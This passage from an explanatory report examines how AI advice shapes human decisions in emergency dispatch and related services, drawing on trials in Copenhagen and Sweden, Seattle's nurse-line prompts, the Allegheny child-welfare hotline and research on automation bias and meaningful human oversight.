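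Even 17.8 percent overstates how often an alert is right when the dispatcher disagrees with it, because that figure includes the easy calls, where she has already recognised the arrest and the alert adds nothing. Blomberg and colleagues estimated what would have happened if dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, including those hidden from dispatchers. They would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 more patients who weren't in arrest. On those figures, only about one in 29 of the alerts that would have changed a dispatcher's decision was right.

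A dispatcher who hears a patient groaning and answering questions therefore has good grounds to dismiss the alert, but the service might reasonably want her to follow it. Each additional recognised arrest meant about 28 unnecessary full responses, and the 1,519 extra responses would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by only 2.7 percent. Some health services would accept that, while others would worry more about the patients who wait while an ambulance and a physician go to someone who doesn't need them. This is a decision for the service to make in advance, because a dispatcher can hardly work it out in 20 seconds.

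Some dispatchers may have followed wrong alerts even though the trial found "no detectable effect." The researchers removed the false alerts after assigning calls to the groups, so the 2.6 points describe only how dispatchers responded to *correct* alerts. Nearly two-thirds of the 4,283 calls with false alerts got a full cardiac arrest response. In many of these the dispatcher probably feared an arrest herself, but in others the alert may have persuaded her. Comparing the shown and hidden groups could have separated these explanations, but the published figure combines the two groups.

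The measured influence of the alerts may be too small because the same dispatchers handled calls in both groups. If the alerts taught them to ask about breathing earlier, they would have done so even on calls where the alert was hidden. Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

### Sweden: choosing between waiting patients

The Swedish trial, known as MADLAD, tested advice on a different decision (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*). When two or more patients are waiting and one ambulance becomes free, the dispatcher has to choose who gets it. The trial ran from February 2021 to December 2024 in Uppsala and, for the last six months, also in neighbouring Västmanland. All the patients were adults whom a nurse had assessed as needing an ambulance without lights and sirens.

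In these centres, nurses take the calls and a separate dispatcher assigns the ambulances. When an ambulance became available, the dispatcher ticked the patients who were competing for it and pressed a button. The software gave each patient a risk score, based on the nurse's notes, the answers to the triage questions and details such as age. Each set of patients was then randomly assigned to the intervention or control group. In the intervention group, a mark appeared beside the patient with the highest score, red if the software's confidence was high and orange if it was low. In the control group, the server stored the scores and displayed nothing.

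In both groups, the dispatcher then talked with the nurses who had spoken to the patients and sent the ambulance to the patient she judged to need it most. She was free not to follow the recommendation.

After exclusions, the study had 1,245 of these situations, involving 2,764 patients. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient with the highest risk score in 80.9 percent of situations when they could see the advice, and in 54.0 percent when they couldn't. The influence of the advice was therefore 26.9 percentage points (with a rough 95 percent interval of 22 to 32), which is far too large to put down to chance.

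Most situations involved only two patients, so someone choosing at random would have matched the software nearly half the time. Dispatchers working without the advice matched it only a little more often, in 54.0 percent of decisions. With the advice, they matched it in 80.9 percent. The advice therefore changed many decisions, and an auditor who knew only the 80.9 percent might have wrongly concluded that dispatchers and the software would usually choose the same patient independently.

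To find out whether patients benefited, the researchers needed a standard of correctness that didn't depend on the software or the dispatchers. They used the National Early Warning Score, which adds up how far a patient's vital signs, such as pulse and breathing rate, are from normal. Ambulance crews took the measurements on arrival, without knowing which group the patient was in. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score, and ties counted as correct too.

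| How the patient was chosen | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| At random | 55.7% |
| By dispatchers, advice hidden | 62.5% |
| By dispatchers, advice shown | 68.3% |
| Always following the advice (estimate) | 72.2% |

The table shows that the task is hard, since experienced staff without advice did less than 7 points better than chance. In every 100 situations, showing the advice switched about 27 choices to the patient the software recommended, but it increased the number of correct choices by only about six. Some of the other switches made no difference because the patients' scores were tied, and some probably sent the ambulance to the less sick patient.

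The evidence that the advice improved dispatchers' decisions is also much weaker than the evidence that it influenced them. The P value for the rise from 62.5 to 68.3 percent was 0.047, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. A few percent of the vital signs were missing, and Spangler and colleagues filled them in with a statistical procedure that has a random element. They report that rerunning it with a different starting number can raise the P value above 0.05.

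The researchers had also planned for about 1,500 situations but stopped early so that the study could go into a doctoral thesis. That is less worrying than stopping because the results look good, but it left the trial too small for a firm answer. The advice probably helped somewhat. A second measure, based on what ambulance crews and hospitals later did for the patients, improved by a similar amount at the first site, from 63.0 to 69.6 percent.

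The 72.2 percent is an estimate the researchers added after the trial. Dispatchers departed from the advice in about 19 percent of situations, and by this estimate their departures led to about four fewer correct choices in every 100. That counts against the idea that staff were catching the software's mistakes. However, the early warning score measures only vital signs. By this standard, a nurse is wrong to put an old man in severe pain ahead of a patient with a slightly faster pulse, though many people would agree with her choice.

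The red and orange marks made almost no difference to how often dispatchers followed the advice. They followed it in 81.7 percent of high-confidence situations and 80.3 percent of low-confidence ones. The patient the software recommended was the correct choice in 78.5 percent of high-confidence situations but only 67.4 percent of low-confidence ones. Dispatchers making good use of the colours would have questioned the advice more often when it was marked orange.

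These two compliance figures are agreement rates, so they don't show how often the advice changed a dispatcher's choice. The article doesn't report how often dispatchers in the control group chose the same patients on their own at each confidence level. If the high-confidence cases were also more obvious, dispatchers might have made more of those choices anyway, and the red marks might have influenced them less than the orange ones did.

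The advice also changed how quickly dispatchers acted, which the formula for influence leaves out. The median time between pressing the button and sending the ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so the result is tentative. A faster decision gets the ambulance moving sooner, but it may also mean a shorter conversation with the nurses, when someone could have noticed that the software was wrong.

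Dispatchers seem to have liked the tool. The intervention group was larger than the control group (660 situations to 585), a difference that chance rarely produces. The researchers suspected that dispatchers might press the button again if no advice appeared, so they programmed the server to keep the same patients in the same group. Even so, dispatchers abandoned 350 comparisons and started another without sending an ambulance. Of those 350, 200 had begun in the control group, which suggests that some dispatchers were trying to get the recommendation. Patients in the two groups had similar characteristics, so Spangler and colleagues think it unlikely that this distorted the results.

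The 26.9-point effect might well be smaller in everyday use, where dispatchers work from a full list of waiting patients that includes the obvious cases. Dispatchers were supposed to leave out situations that distance or conditions at the scene would decide, such as a patient lying outdoors in the cold. The remaining cases were mostly close decisions, which advice is most likely to change. The effect didn't appear to come from novelty, since the researchers found no clear change over nearly four years in how often dispatchers followed the advice.

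### Comparing the two trials

| | Copenhagen | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended action | Treat the call as a cardiac arrest | Send the ambulance to the patient with the highest risk score |
| Taken with advice shown | 93.1% | 80.9% |
| Taken with advice hidden | 90.5% | 54.0% |
| Influence | 2.6 points (not distinguishable from zero) | 26.9 points |
| Highest possible influence | 9.5 points | 46.0 points |

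The last row of the table is a reason not to conclude that Danish dispatchers resist advice more than Swedish ones do. The software could change little in Copenhagen because dispatchers already recognised nine in ten of the arrests it flagged correctly. In Sweden, dispatchers would have chosen a different patient from the one the software recommended in 46 percent of situations, and the advice changed somewhat more than half of those decisions. The equivalent share in Copenhagen was about a quarter, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true share could be anywhere from zero to above Sweden's.

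The two decisions also differed in the information available to the dispatcher. In Copenhagen, she was talking to the caller and could ask again about the breathing. The Swedish dispatcher was comparing patients her colleagues had assessed, and she had requested the comparison by pressing a button. Neither trial can show which of these differences mattered most. But they do show that influence is specific to the tool, the decision and the staff, so a result from one centre can't replace a measurement at another.

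### Seattle: prompts to divert callers

Seattle has the best-documented case of live AI advice in an American dispatch centre, but nobody has published a measurement of how much the advice influences dispatchers. The case began with a nurse line, which the Seattle Fire Department (2022) announced in February 2022. Dispatchers could now transfer 911 callers with non-emergency problems to nurses, and the department expected to transfer roughly 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year. The city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response, operates the line from Texas. The nurses can give advice, arrange a video appointment or a ride to a clinic, or order an ambulance.

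The AI came later. In the Seattle Times investigation *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, Beekman (2026) reports that the department signed a data-sharing agreement in 2019 with Corti, a Danish company whose cardiac arrest software Copenhagen researchers had studied. At first the department used Corti's AI only to check completed calls, such as whether dispatchers had asked the right questions. In December 2023 it turned on prompts during live calls. The software now processes every 911 medical call, and when a call seems suitable for the nurse line, a message on the dispatcher's screen suggests the transfer.

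Officials have consistently said that dispatchers decide. Chris Lombard, an assistant fire chief, told Beekman that the dispatcher "still has the ultimate authority" and that the department doesn't penalise dispatchers who ignore the prompts. A Corti spokesperson said that a trained dispatcher makes every determination on a 911 call. If all this is accurate, the prompts are advice and not instructions, in the sense explained earlier. But dispatchers' freedom to refuse advice doesn't show how much it influences them. The Swedish dispatchers were also free to refuse, and the advice still changed about 27 in every 100 choices.

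The only published number relevant to the AI's influence on dispatchers is an increase in calls diverted to the nurse line. In a 2024 Corti news release, Michael Sayre, the fire department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, credited the company's technology and its prompts with a 50 percent increase. In May 2026, after the Seattle Times asked questions, a department spokesperson corrected the figure to 32 percent.

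Even the corrected figure can't isolate the effect of the prompts, because it compares a period before them with a period after, and other things changed in between. The nurse line was less than two years old when the prompts began, so dispatchers may still have been getting used to it. The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, has described a rapidly rising call load, which would increase diversions even if dispatchers diverted the same share of calls. Managers who buy software to encourage diversion may also encourage it in other ways. The prompts could account for very little of the 32 percent, all of it, or even more if something else was reducing diversions.

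A 32 percent rise also can't be compared with the Swedish 26.9 points. In an invented example, diversions rise from 6,000 to 7,920 a year, an increase of 32 percent, and the prompts cause all 1,920 extra diversions. If prompts appeared on 10,000 calls, they raised the diversion rate on those calls by about 19 points, but if they appeared on only 4,000, they raised it by 48. Nobody can tell which is closer to the truth without knowing how many prompts appeared and how many of those callers the dispatchers would have diverted anyway.

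Sayre had hoped that the prompts would lead dispatchers to use the nurse line at similar rates, but at a symposium in 2025 he said that this hadn't happened. If all the dispatchers had closely followed the same software, the differences between them should have shrunk. Perhaps some follow the prompts while others ignore them. In that case, an average would not show how much dispatchers vary, and a caller's chance of going to the nurse line would still depend heavily on which dispatcher answered.

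At the same symposium, Sayre said the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to turn it on for more serious calls. That claim is hard to reconcile with Lombard's statement to Beekman that the department had no metrics to share on whether the AI was improving outcomes for callers. A rise in diversions to the nurse line doesn't show that the right callers were sent there.

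A wrong diversion in Seattle is especially hard to detect. When a nurse decides that a diverted caller needs an ambulance, the city's response-time standards don't apply to that ambulance, and the city doesn't track how long it takes. Some callers have waited for hours, including a woman whose death in 2022, before the AI prompts began, led to a lawsuit. The department also didn't tell callers that software was analysing their calls, so those who went to the nurse line after a prompt couldn't know that it had played any part.

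### What has happened since June 2026

The Seattle Times investigation led the city council's public safety committee to take up the matter on 8 September. Beekman reported in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that Scoggins repeated the department's position, telling the committee that the software can put a message on the screen but the decision to send the call to the nurse line "still rests with the dispatcher". Councilmember Rob Saka welcomed this and spoke of keeping "humans in the loop".

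The officials had less information about what happens to calls afterwards. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reported that Scoggins acknowledged a gap in tracking calls after a transfer. *Gun violence “crisis” prompts Public Safety Committee to recommend $418,000 consultant* (Steen, 2026), which covered the same meeting, quoted a presenter as saying of a diverted call, "It's gone." Steen gives an estimate of 9,000 diverted calls but doesn't say what period it covers. If the figure is yearly, the line is handling about as many calls as the department expected in 2022, before it had any live AI prompts.

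The committee's chair, Bob Kettle, wants the city to track how long patients wait for ambulances that nurses order and to consider time limits for those waits. That would require the contractor's agreement. Tracking the waits would also help measure the prompts' effect on patients, which requires data on what happened to those patients.

The department has been more open about a different Corti product. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), dated 31 August, covers a trial of software that transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients. Crews are to tell patients about the transcription beforehand, leave it off if they object, and check the text before copying anything into the medical record. The assessment doesn't cover the live 911 prompts, and callers aren't told about them even though they may help decide whether a caller gets an ambulance.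 Dispatchers could hardly ask for consent during an emergency call, but the department could at least have published a notice on its website.

According to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), a 2019 internal memo that came to light in November had warned that the AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race, and nobody addressed this before the live prompts began. Experts called for the department to suspend the technology until a public evaluation is complete. The University of Washington is evaluating the program, as officials had told the council in September. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a less reliable source because it is a summary produced partly with AI tools, reports that the evaluation has no published results or timeline yet, and that the mayor's office has promised an update on all the city's AI uses in early 2027.

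A suspension could provide some of the missing evidence if the department kept the software running in shadow mode, with its prompts hidden from dispatchers. After a few months, the evaluators would know how often dispatchers, without prompts, divert the callers whom the software would have flagged. Hiding the prompts on a random half of the flagged calls would be better, because it would separate the prompts' effect from that of other changes in the city. The risk to callers would be small, because those whose prompts were hidden would rely on a dispatcher's judgment alone, as every caller did before December 2023.

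The evaluators could also calculate the influence separately for callers with and without a strong accent, which would directly test part of the 2019 warning. Software errors involving accents do more harm if dispatchers follow the prompts than if they mostly ignore them.

Until someone does this, we won't know how much the software affects decisions, even if we are assured that the dispatcher makes them. Scoggins's assurance would have been just as accurate in Copenhagen, where the alerts had no detectable effect on whether dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest, as in Sweden, where the advice changed about a quarter of the decisions.

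## What a person needs in order to check a recommendation

Advice can change many decisions without improving them. The measure of influence counts every switch a dispatcher makes to the patient the software recommends, whether or not that patient is the sicker one. Having a person decide helps the caller only if that person can recognise and reject a wrong recommendation. Meaningful review requires someone with the time, information, skill and authority to do this.

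*Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) explores where AI might help at the hub from which a clinician and an allocator send intensive-care teams, by helicopter or car, to patients anywhere in Wales. The clinician and allocator watch a list of nearly 2,000 emergency medical calls a day and send a team to about 15. Staff were reluctant to let software suggest dispatches. They thought human oversight would be meaningful only if the person had reviewed the information from the call, which at this hub usually means listening in or contacting someone at the scene. Otherwise, they wanted to see the software's reasons and the evidence behind them.

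These opinions come from a small team of specialists who hadn't used the tool. Most dispatchers have less clinical training and might ask for less. But the researchers also spent more than 50 hours in the hub, and their account of the work shows why checking a recommendation can be difficult.

### Six conditions for meaningful review

Most obviously, a person needs time. On average, the hub's staff speak to each other or to someone outside every two minutes. Their list holds about 100 calls at quiet times and may hold 250 at busy ones, and fewer than 50 fit on a screen. If software ranked 250 calls and a clinician spent 20 seconds checking each one, she would need 83 minutes, and the list would change long before she finished. If she checked only the top few, she wouldn't know whether a call near the bottom should be ranked higher.

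The dispatcher also needs information from a source other than the software and the record it reads. Wilson and colleagues give the example of someone who falls and ends up under a heavy object. If the call-taker codes the call as a fall, the protocol's questions will be about the fall, and the record may show a drop from a small height and no crush injury. Software that reads the record would rank the patient too low. A dispatcher who checked the ranking against the same record would agree with it, and her agreement would look like independent confirmation. To catch the mistake, she would have to listen to the call or speak to someone at the scene.

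Time and information don't help a person who lacks the skill to use them. The call list in Wales once had a function that let call-takers flag calls for the critical care team. Most call-takers are experienced but have no clinical training, and they found it hard to recognise patients who needed the team. They missed many of them and flagged many others who didn't need it, and the function was eventually dropped. If the same call-takers had to check flags made by an AI system, they would struggle to see which were wrong, because that takes much the same skill.

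A dispatcher who notices an error also needs the authority to correct it. At a centre where software moves a call to the nurse line and only a supervisor can bring it back, a dispatcher might hear the caller's speech begin to slur while the supervisor is busy with a motorway crash. The centre can truthfully say that a human is able to overrule the software, even though the dispatcher who heard the slurring has to wait for the supervisor.

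Staff also need to be able to reject a recommendation without a penalty. Discipline is the obvious penalty, but a small nuisance repeated forty times a shift may have the same effect. If managers judge dispatchers on speed, and each rejection opens a form that takes 40 seconds to fill in, dispatchers will learn to object only when they are certain, which may not be often. Asking for reasons may still stop people from rejecting good advice on a whim. A centre that wants reasons could ask for them on a random sample of decisions, including those where the dispatcher agreed.

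The last condition is that the person has a workable alternative to the recommendation. Suppose the software recommends the nurse line for a man with abdominal pain. The dispatcher thinks he needs an ambulance, but the next one is four hours away. She may accept a diversion she believes is wrong because a nurse now seems better than nobody for four hours, and the log will record that she agreed. The Welsh critical care teams face this kind of shortage when they have finished treating a patient, because they can be unable to leave until an ordinary ambulance arrives to take over.

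An organisation can give dispatchers authority by adding a line to a policy, but time, skill and spare ambulances cost money. This may be why assurances about AI advice often mention the dispatcher's authority but rarely her workload.

### Selective reliance

A person who reviews advice well follows it when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Selective reliance measures the difference:

selective reliance = P(follow | advice right) − P(follow | advice wrong)

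The highest possible value is 100 percentage points, for someone who follows all the right advice and none of the wrong advice. A value of zero means she follows wrong advice as often as right advice, and a negative value means she follows wrong advice more often.

In an invented example, two dispatchers, Ines and Joan, each receive 100 recommendations. Each recommendation is either to send the caller to a nurse or to keep her in the queue for an ambulance. The software is right 80 times and wrong 20 times.

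| | Ines | Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 76 of 80 (95%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| All recommendations followed | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Selective reliance | 75 points | 0 points |
| Correct final decisions | 92 | 68 |

Joan and Ines both agree with 80 percent of the software's recommendations, but Joan lets through four times as many errors as Ines. A manager who looked only at the agreement rate would miss this difference. Joan also makes fewer correct decisions than the software would have made alone, because she rejects 16 good recommendations and catches only four bad ones. Ines makes 12 more correct decisions than the software would have.

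Selective reliance also differs from influence. A third dispatcher might never look at the prompts and still choose correctly 90 percent of the time, whether the software is right or wrong. She would take the recommended action on 90 percent of the calls where it is right and 10 percent of those where it is wrong. Her selective reliance would be 80 points, higher than Ines's, although the software has no influence on her. To find out whether staff make good use of advice, a centre would have to hide it on some calls and measure influence separately for right and wrong recommendations. Ideally, showing the advice makes dispatchers more likely to take the right actions and no more likely to take the wrong ones.

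It is hard to find out which recommendations were wrong. Wilson and colleagues considered judging dispatches by whether the critical care team carried out a specialist treatment at the scene. But a patient who died before the team could treat him would count as not having needed the team, and patients who needed a team but didn't get one hardly appear in the data. Whether a clinician was right to look into a call also depends on what else was on the list at the time. A centre can still estimate selective reliance by having experts review a sample of calls without seeing the recommendation, but this takes up the time of clinicians who are already scarce.

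### Following too much and following too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence should lead a person to reject it. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong output, such as advice to divert a caller whose symptoms plainly call for an ambulance. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A call-taker could make this second error without receiving a recommendation, by no longer asking about breathing because no cardiac arrest alert has appeared.

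Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which people ignore correct recommendations. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, discusses the Copenhagen trial in these terms and suggests that dispatchers may have disregarded the alerts because so many were false, because they hadn't been trained well enough, or because they didn't trust software that gave no reasons. She acknowledges that no study has tested these explanations. Hildt also notes that the software and the dispatchers tended to miss the same patients, though the software missed fewer. This limits what review can do, because neither can correct the other when a caller's description misleads both.

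Whether over-reliance or under-reliance on AI is more common seems to depend on the setting. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which physicians reading medical images changed correct diagnoses to match wrong suggestions from AI. It also cites a 2025 systematic review that found under-reliance more common overall. A service can therefore easily prepare for the wrong problem. Warning dispatchers not to trust the software might help if they follow it blindly but do harm if they already ignore it.

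Both failures reduce the benefit of combining a person with software. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g) to compare experiments that measured different things. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). In more than 95 percent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as with advisory systems in dispatch.

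The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe illustrates this with AI that was 73 percent accurate on two tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
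|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves and when to trust the software. If so, people need the skill that the software is supposed to supplement in order to judge when to rely on it. This is a problem for advisory systems, because organisations usually buy them for decisions their staff find difficult. The Swedish dispatchers, who were only slightly better than chance without the advice, may have faced this problem.

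*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they restricted their analysis to studies from 2022 and 2023. This makes the negative average less certain, but a newer analysis of almost entirely different studies, all on generative AI, found much the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison.

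AI agents did the searching, selection and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the results may contain errors. The experiments also cover very different tasks, including creative work, so few people would want to use their average to set staffing in a dispatch centre. Still, the two analyses make it hard to defend the common assumption that a person and a machine together must be at least as good as either alone. They don't show that a centre should remove the dispatcher, because average performance gives no special weight to a rare, fatal mistake. A dispatcher who makes several harmless errors but catches the fatal one may be well worth having.

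### The child-welfare hotline

Some of the best evidence that staff can catch errors comes from a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports to send for investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later be removed from home or reported again. If the risk of removal was high enough, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

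The county later discovered that some of the scores were wrong because a fault in the database queries had returned zeros for parts of some families' histories. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to study decisions made with wrong scores, which no ethics board would let researchers introduce deliberately. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

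The tool influenced which families workers investigated. Before its introduction, workers investigated 58 percent of the reports that would have received the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 percent.

But the workers still used their own judgment, and they were especially good at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. When a correct calculation would have produced the mandatory label, they investigated at roughly the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. They seem to have been right to be suspicious. Among the reports they investigated in the 11 to 15 range, more than half of the under-scored ones led the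 county to provide services to the family, compared with 15 percent of the others.

The workers were less good at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all reports labelled mandatory and 57 percent of those that shouldn't have had the label. The 66 percent includes the wrongly labelled reports, so workers must have followed correct labels a little over 9 points more often than wrong ones. That gap is modest, but it probably understates their judgment, because some wrongly labelled reports may have fallen just short of the threshold and still deserved an investigation.

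De-Arteaga and colleagues think that working conditions explain much of the result, though they couldn't test this. Workers had heard the call, and they had time to look up the family's records in the county's own system, which still showed the history that the tool had lost. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The hotline met several conditions for meaningful review, even with the hurdle of a supervisor's approval.

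This error was also easy for a reviewer to check, because the correct information was on another screen. A model can also give a poor prediction from accurate data, and then no other screen would reveal the mistake. In dispatch, a call-taker has a decent chance of noticing that software misinterpreted a caller with a strong accent, because she heard the caller too. She is much less likely to notice that it gives too little weight to a symptom she also thinks is minor.

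### Remedies

One remedy is to have the dispatcher decide before she sees the advice, so that she has to consider the case herself and can't simply look for reasons to agree. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites experiments in which this reduced over-reliance, which it describes as often a rational trade-off between the effort of checking and the expected benefit. Deciding first changes that trade-off because she has already done most of the work of checking when the advice appears.

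In the Swedish tool, this would have taken one extra click, with the dispatcher marking her choice of patient before the software displayed its own. The centre would also have gained a record of how often she changed her mind, and in which direction. The method suits a cardiac arrest alert less well, because holding back the alert until the dispatcher has decided could delay chest compressions, and speed is the main reason for having the alert. People who have committed to an answer may also become too reluctant to give it up, so a centre would need to check that its dispatchers hadn't gone from accepting wrong recommendations to rejecting correct ones.

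The evidence on explanations is mixed. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. *Human-AI Complementarity* reports that both can increase over-reliance. In the Swedish trial, coloured confidence marks barely changed how often dispatchers followed the advice. But in their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that working with an AI improved people's performance more when the AI gave an explanation.

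These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate average performance from the ability to catch errors. If the AI is usually right, explanations that persuade people to follow it more often will improve their average performance, even if they are equally persuasive when the AI is wrong. So a gain over people working alone doesn't show that explanations help anyone catch errors. Hildt suggests that explanations might have raised compliance in Copenhagen, which could be true even if they wouldn't have made the dispatchers better at reviewing the AI's recommendations.

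Explanations may help more when people find out whether they were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had any conditions where participants learned the correct answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, people working with AI did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both, they tended to do better (g = 0.3), but that estimate rests on 24 results and its credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies deliberately varied whether participants got feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. The idea still makes sense, because people can hardly learn when to distrust a machine if they never find out when it was wrong.

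Most dispatchers are in that position. Seattle's fire department has admitted that it loses track of calls after transferring them to the nurse line, so a dispatcher who wrongly diverts someone will probably never know. The clinicians at the Welsh hub get better feedback because they spend most of their shifts in the field teams, treating the kind of patients they send colleagues to. They also regularly discuss cases that did not turn out as they expected. Few centres could copy that rota, but many could send dispatchers a monthly list of what happened to the callers they diverted.

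A good explanation for a dispatcher would also have to be short. The Welsh clinicians said they could ask a colleague to explain a judgment and get a concise answer that was easy to challenge, but they expected software to be wordy and hard to question. An alert that showed the caller's own words, such as "he's making a snoring noise", might work better than a paragraph of reasoning because the call-taker could compare it with what she had just heard.

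General training doesn't seem to be enough. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research showing that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the output. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites work suggesting that training on a system's particular strengths and weaknesses is more promising. In the Allegheny study, De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who joined after the tool was introduced would catch errors as well as those who had learned the job without it. In case they wouldn't, a dispatch centre could have new staff learn with the prompts turned off, and perhaps turn them off for everyone on occasional shifts.

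The most basic thing a person needs in order to check a recommendation is time, and a lower workload would help provide it. The evidence for this is indirect. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance, and Wilson and colleagues observed that the hub's staff look into fewer calls when they are busy. But centres usually buy AI because they are short of staff. If software takes over the complaints about fireworks, call-takers can review advice on emergencies better, provided managers leave them some of the time this saves. Their review will probably get worse if managers use the savings to cut a post.

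A centre can also change the step at which advice appears. Staff at the Welsh hub strongly preferred help at the earliest step, deciding which calls on the long list to open. Wilson and colleagues therefore propose a simple score beside each call. The clinician would open a high-scoring call, read the details, perhaps listen in, and only then decide whether to send a team. She would check the score as part of her normal work, and a score that was too high would waste a little of her time. This fits the finding in *AutoAnalysis* that people and AI did better when they divided a task between them.

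A score that was too low would be more dangerous, because the clinician might never open the call. This risk already exists because staff leave many calls unopened, but the score could make the same sort of patient easy to miss every time. The hub could reduce this risk by having someone open a random sample of low-scoring calls on each shift.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

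Green thinks that even good remedies of this kind do not address the main problem. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that staff must have discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None of those seven, which include the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, defines the word precisely.

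Green's argument has two steps. The first is that people can't do what the policies ask of them. Staff often accept wrong outputs, and when they override an algorithm, they tend to make the decision worse. American judges, for example, have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green also argues that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

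Second, a safeguard that doesn't work can be worse than none, because it makes a bad tool look acceptable. An agency that would never let a flawed algorithm decide alone may adopt it if a person oversees it, and the public will worry less. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who used the tool. Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes the blame in this way a moral crumple zone.

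Green also finds a contradiction in how officials defend such tools. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, partly because the judge in that case would have passed the same sentence without it. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. Seattle's fire department comes close to the same contradiction when it credits the prompts with an increase in diversions and reassures the public that dispatchers make the decisions. Both statements can be true, but saying that dispatchers decide doesn't address concerns that the prompts lead to more diversions.

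Green proposes replacing human oversight as the main safeguard with *institutional oversight*, which has two stages. In the first, the agency must justify in writing why an algorithm should play any part in the decision. It should rule out some uses altogether, and it needs a stronger case the more a decision depends on individual circumstances. If the plan relies on staff to catch errors, the agency must show by experiment that they can, starting with laypeople in a laboratory and moving on to practitioners. It must also plan to monitor overrides once the system is in use. In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body must approve it before the system goes live. Green's model for a city is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

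Seattle went in nearly the reverse order. Its fire department was using live prompts long before the council committee considered them. The outside evaluation, which Green would have put first, is still under way.

Imperfect review still catches some errors. Workers at the Allegheny hotline caught many, and De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that agencies should design systems to strengthen this ability, since faults like the one in the county's database will always occur. Green acknowledges their finding but cites other evidence that an algorithm's errors make experts' judgments worse. His summary of the research may be somewhat too bleak, because much of the evidence comes from experiments in which participants had little experience, no feedback and no information beyond what was on the screen. The hotline workers' performance suggests that staff can do better in better conditions.

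But catching some errors isn't enough to make review worthwhile, because reviewers also reject good advice. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

share of advice wrong × share of wrong advice rejected > share of advice right × share of right advice rejected

In a hypothetical dispatch centre, software makes 1,000 recommendations to divert a caller, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Dispatchers reject 30 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones. They catch 30 errors but create 45 new ones, so the total is 115 errors, compared with 100 if they had accepted every recommendation. This happens even though their selective reliance, the gap between the two rejection rates, is 25 points.

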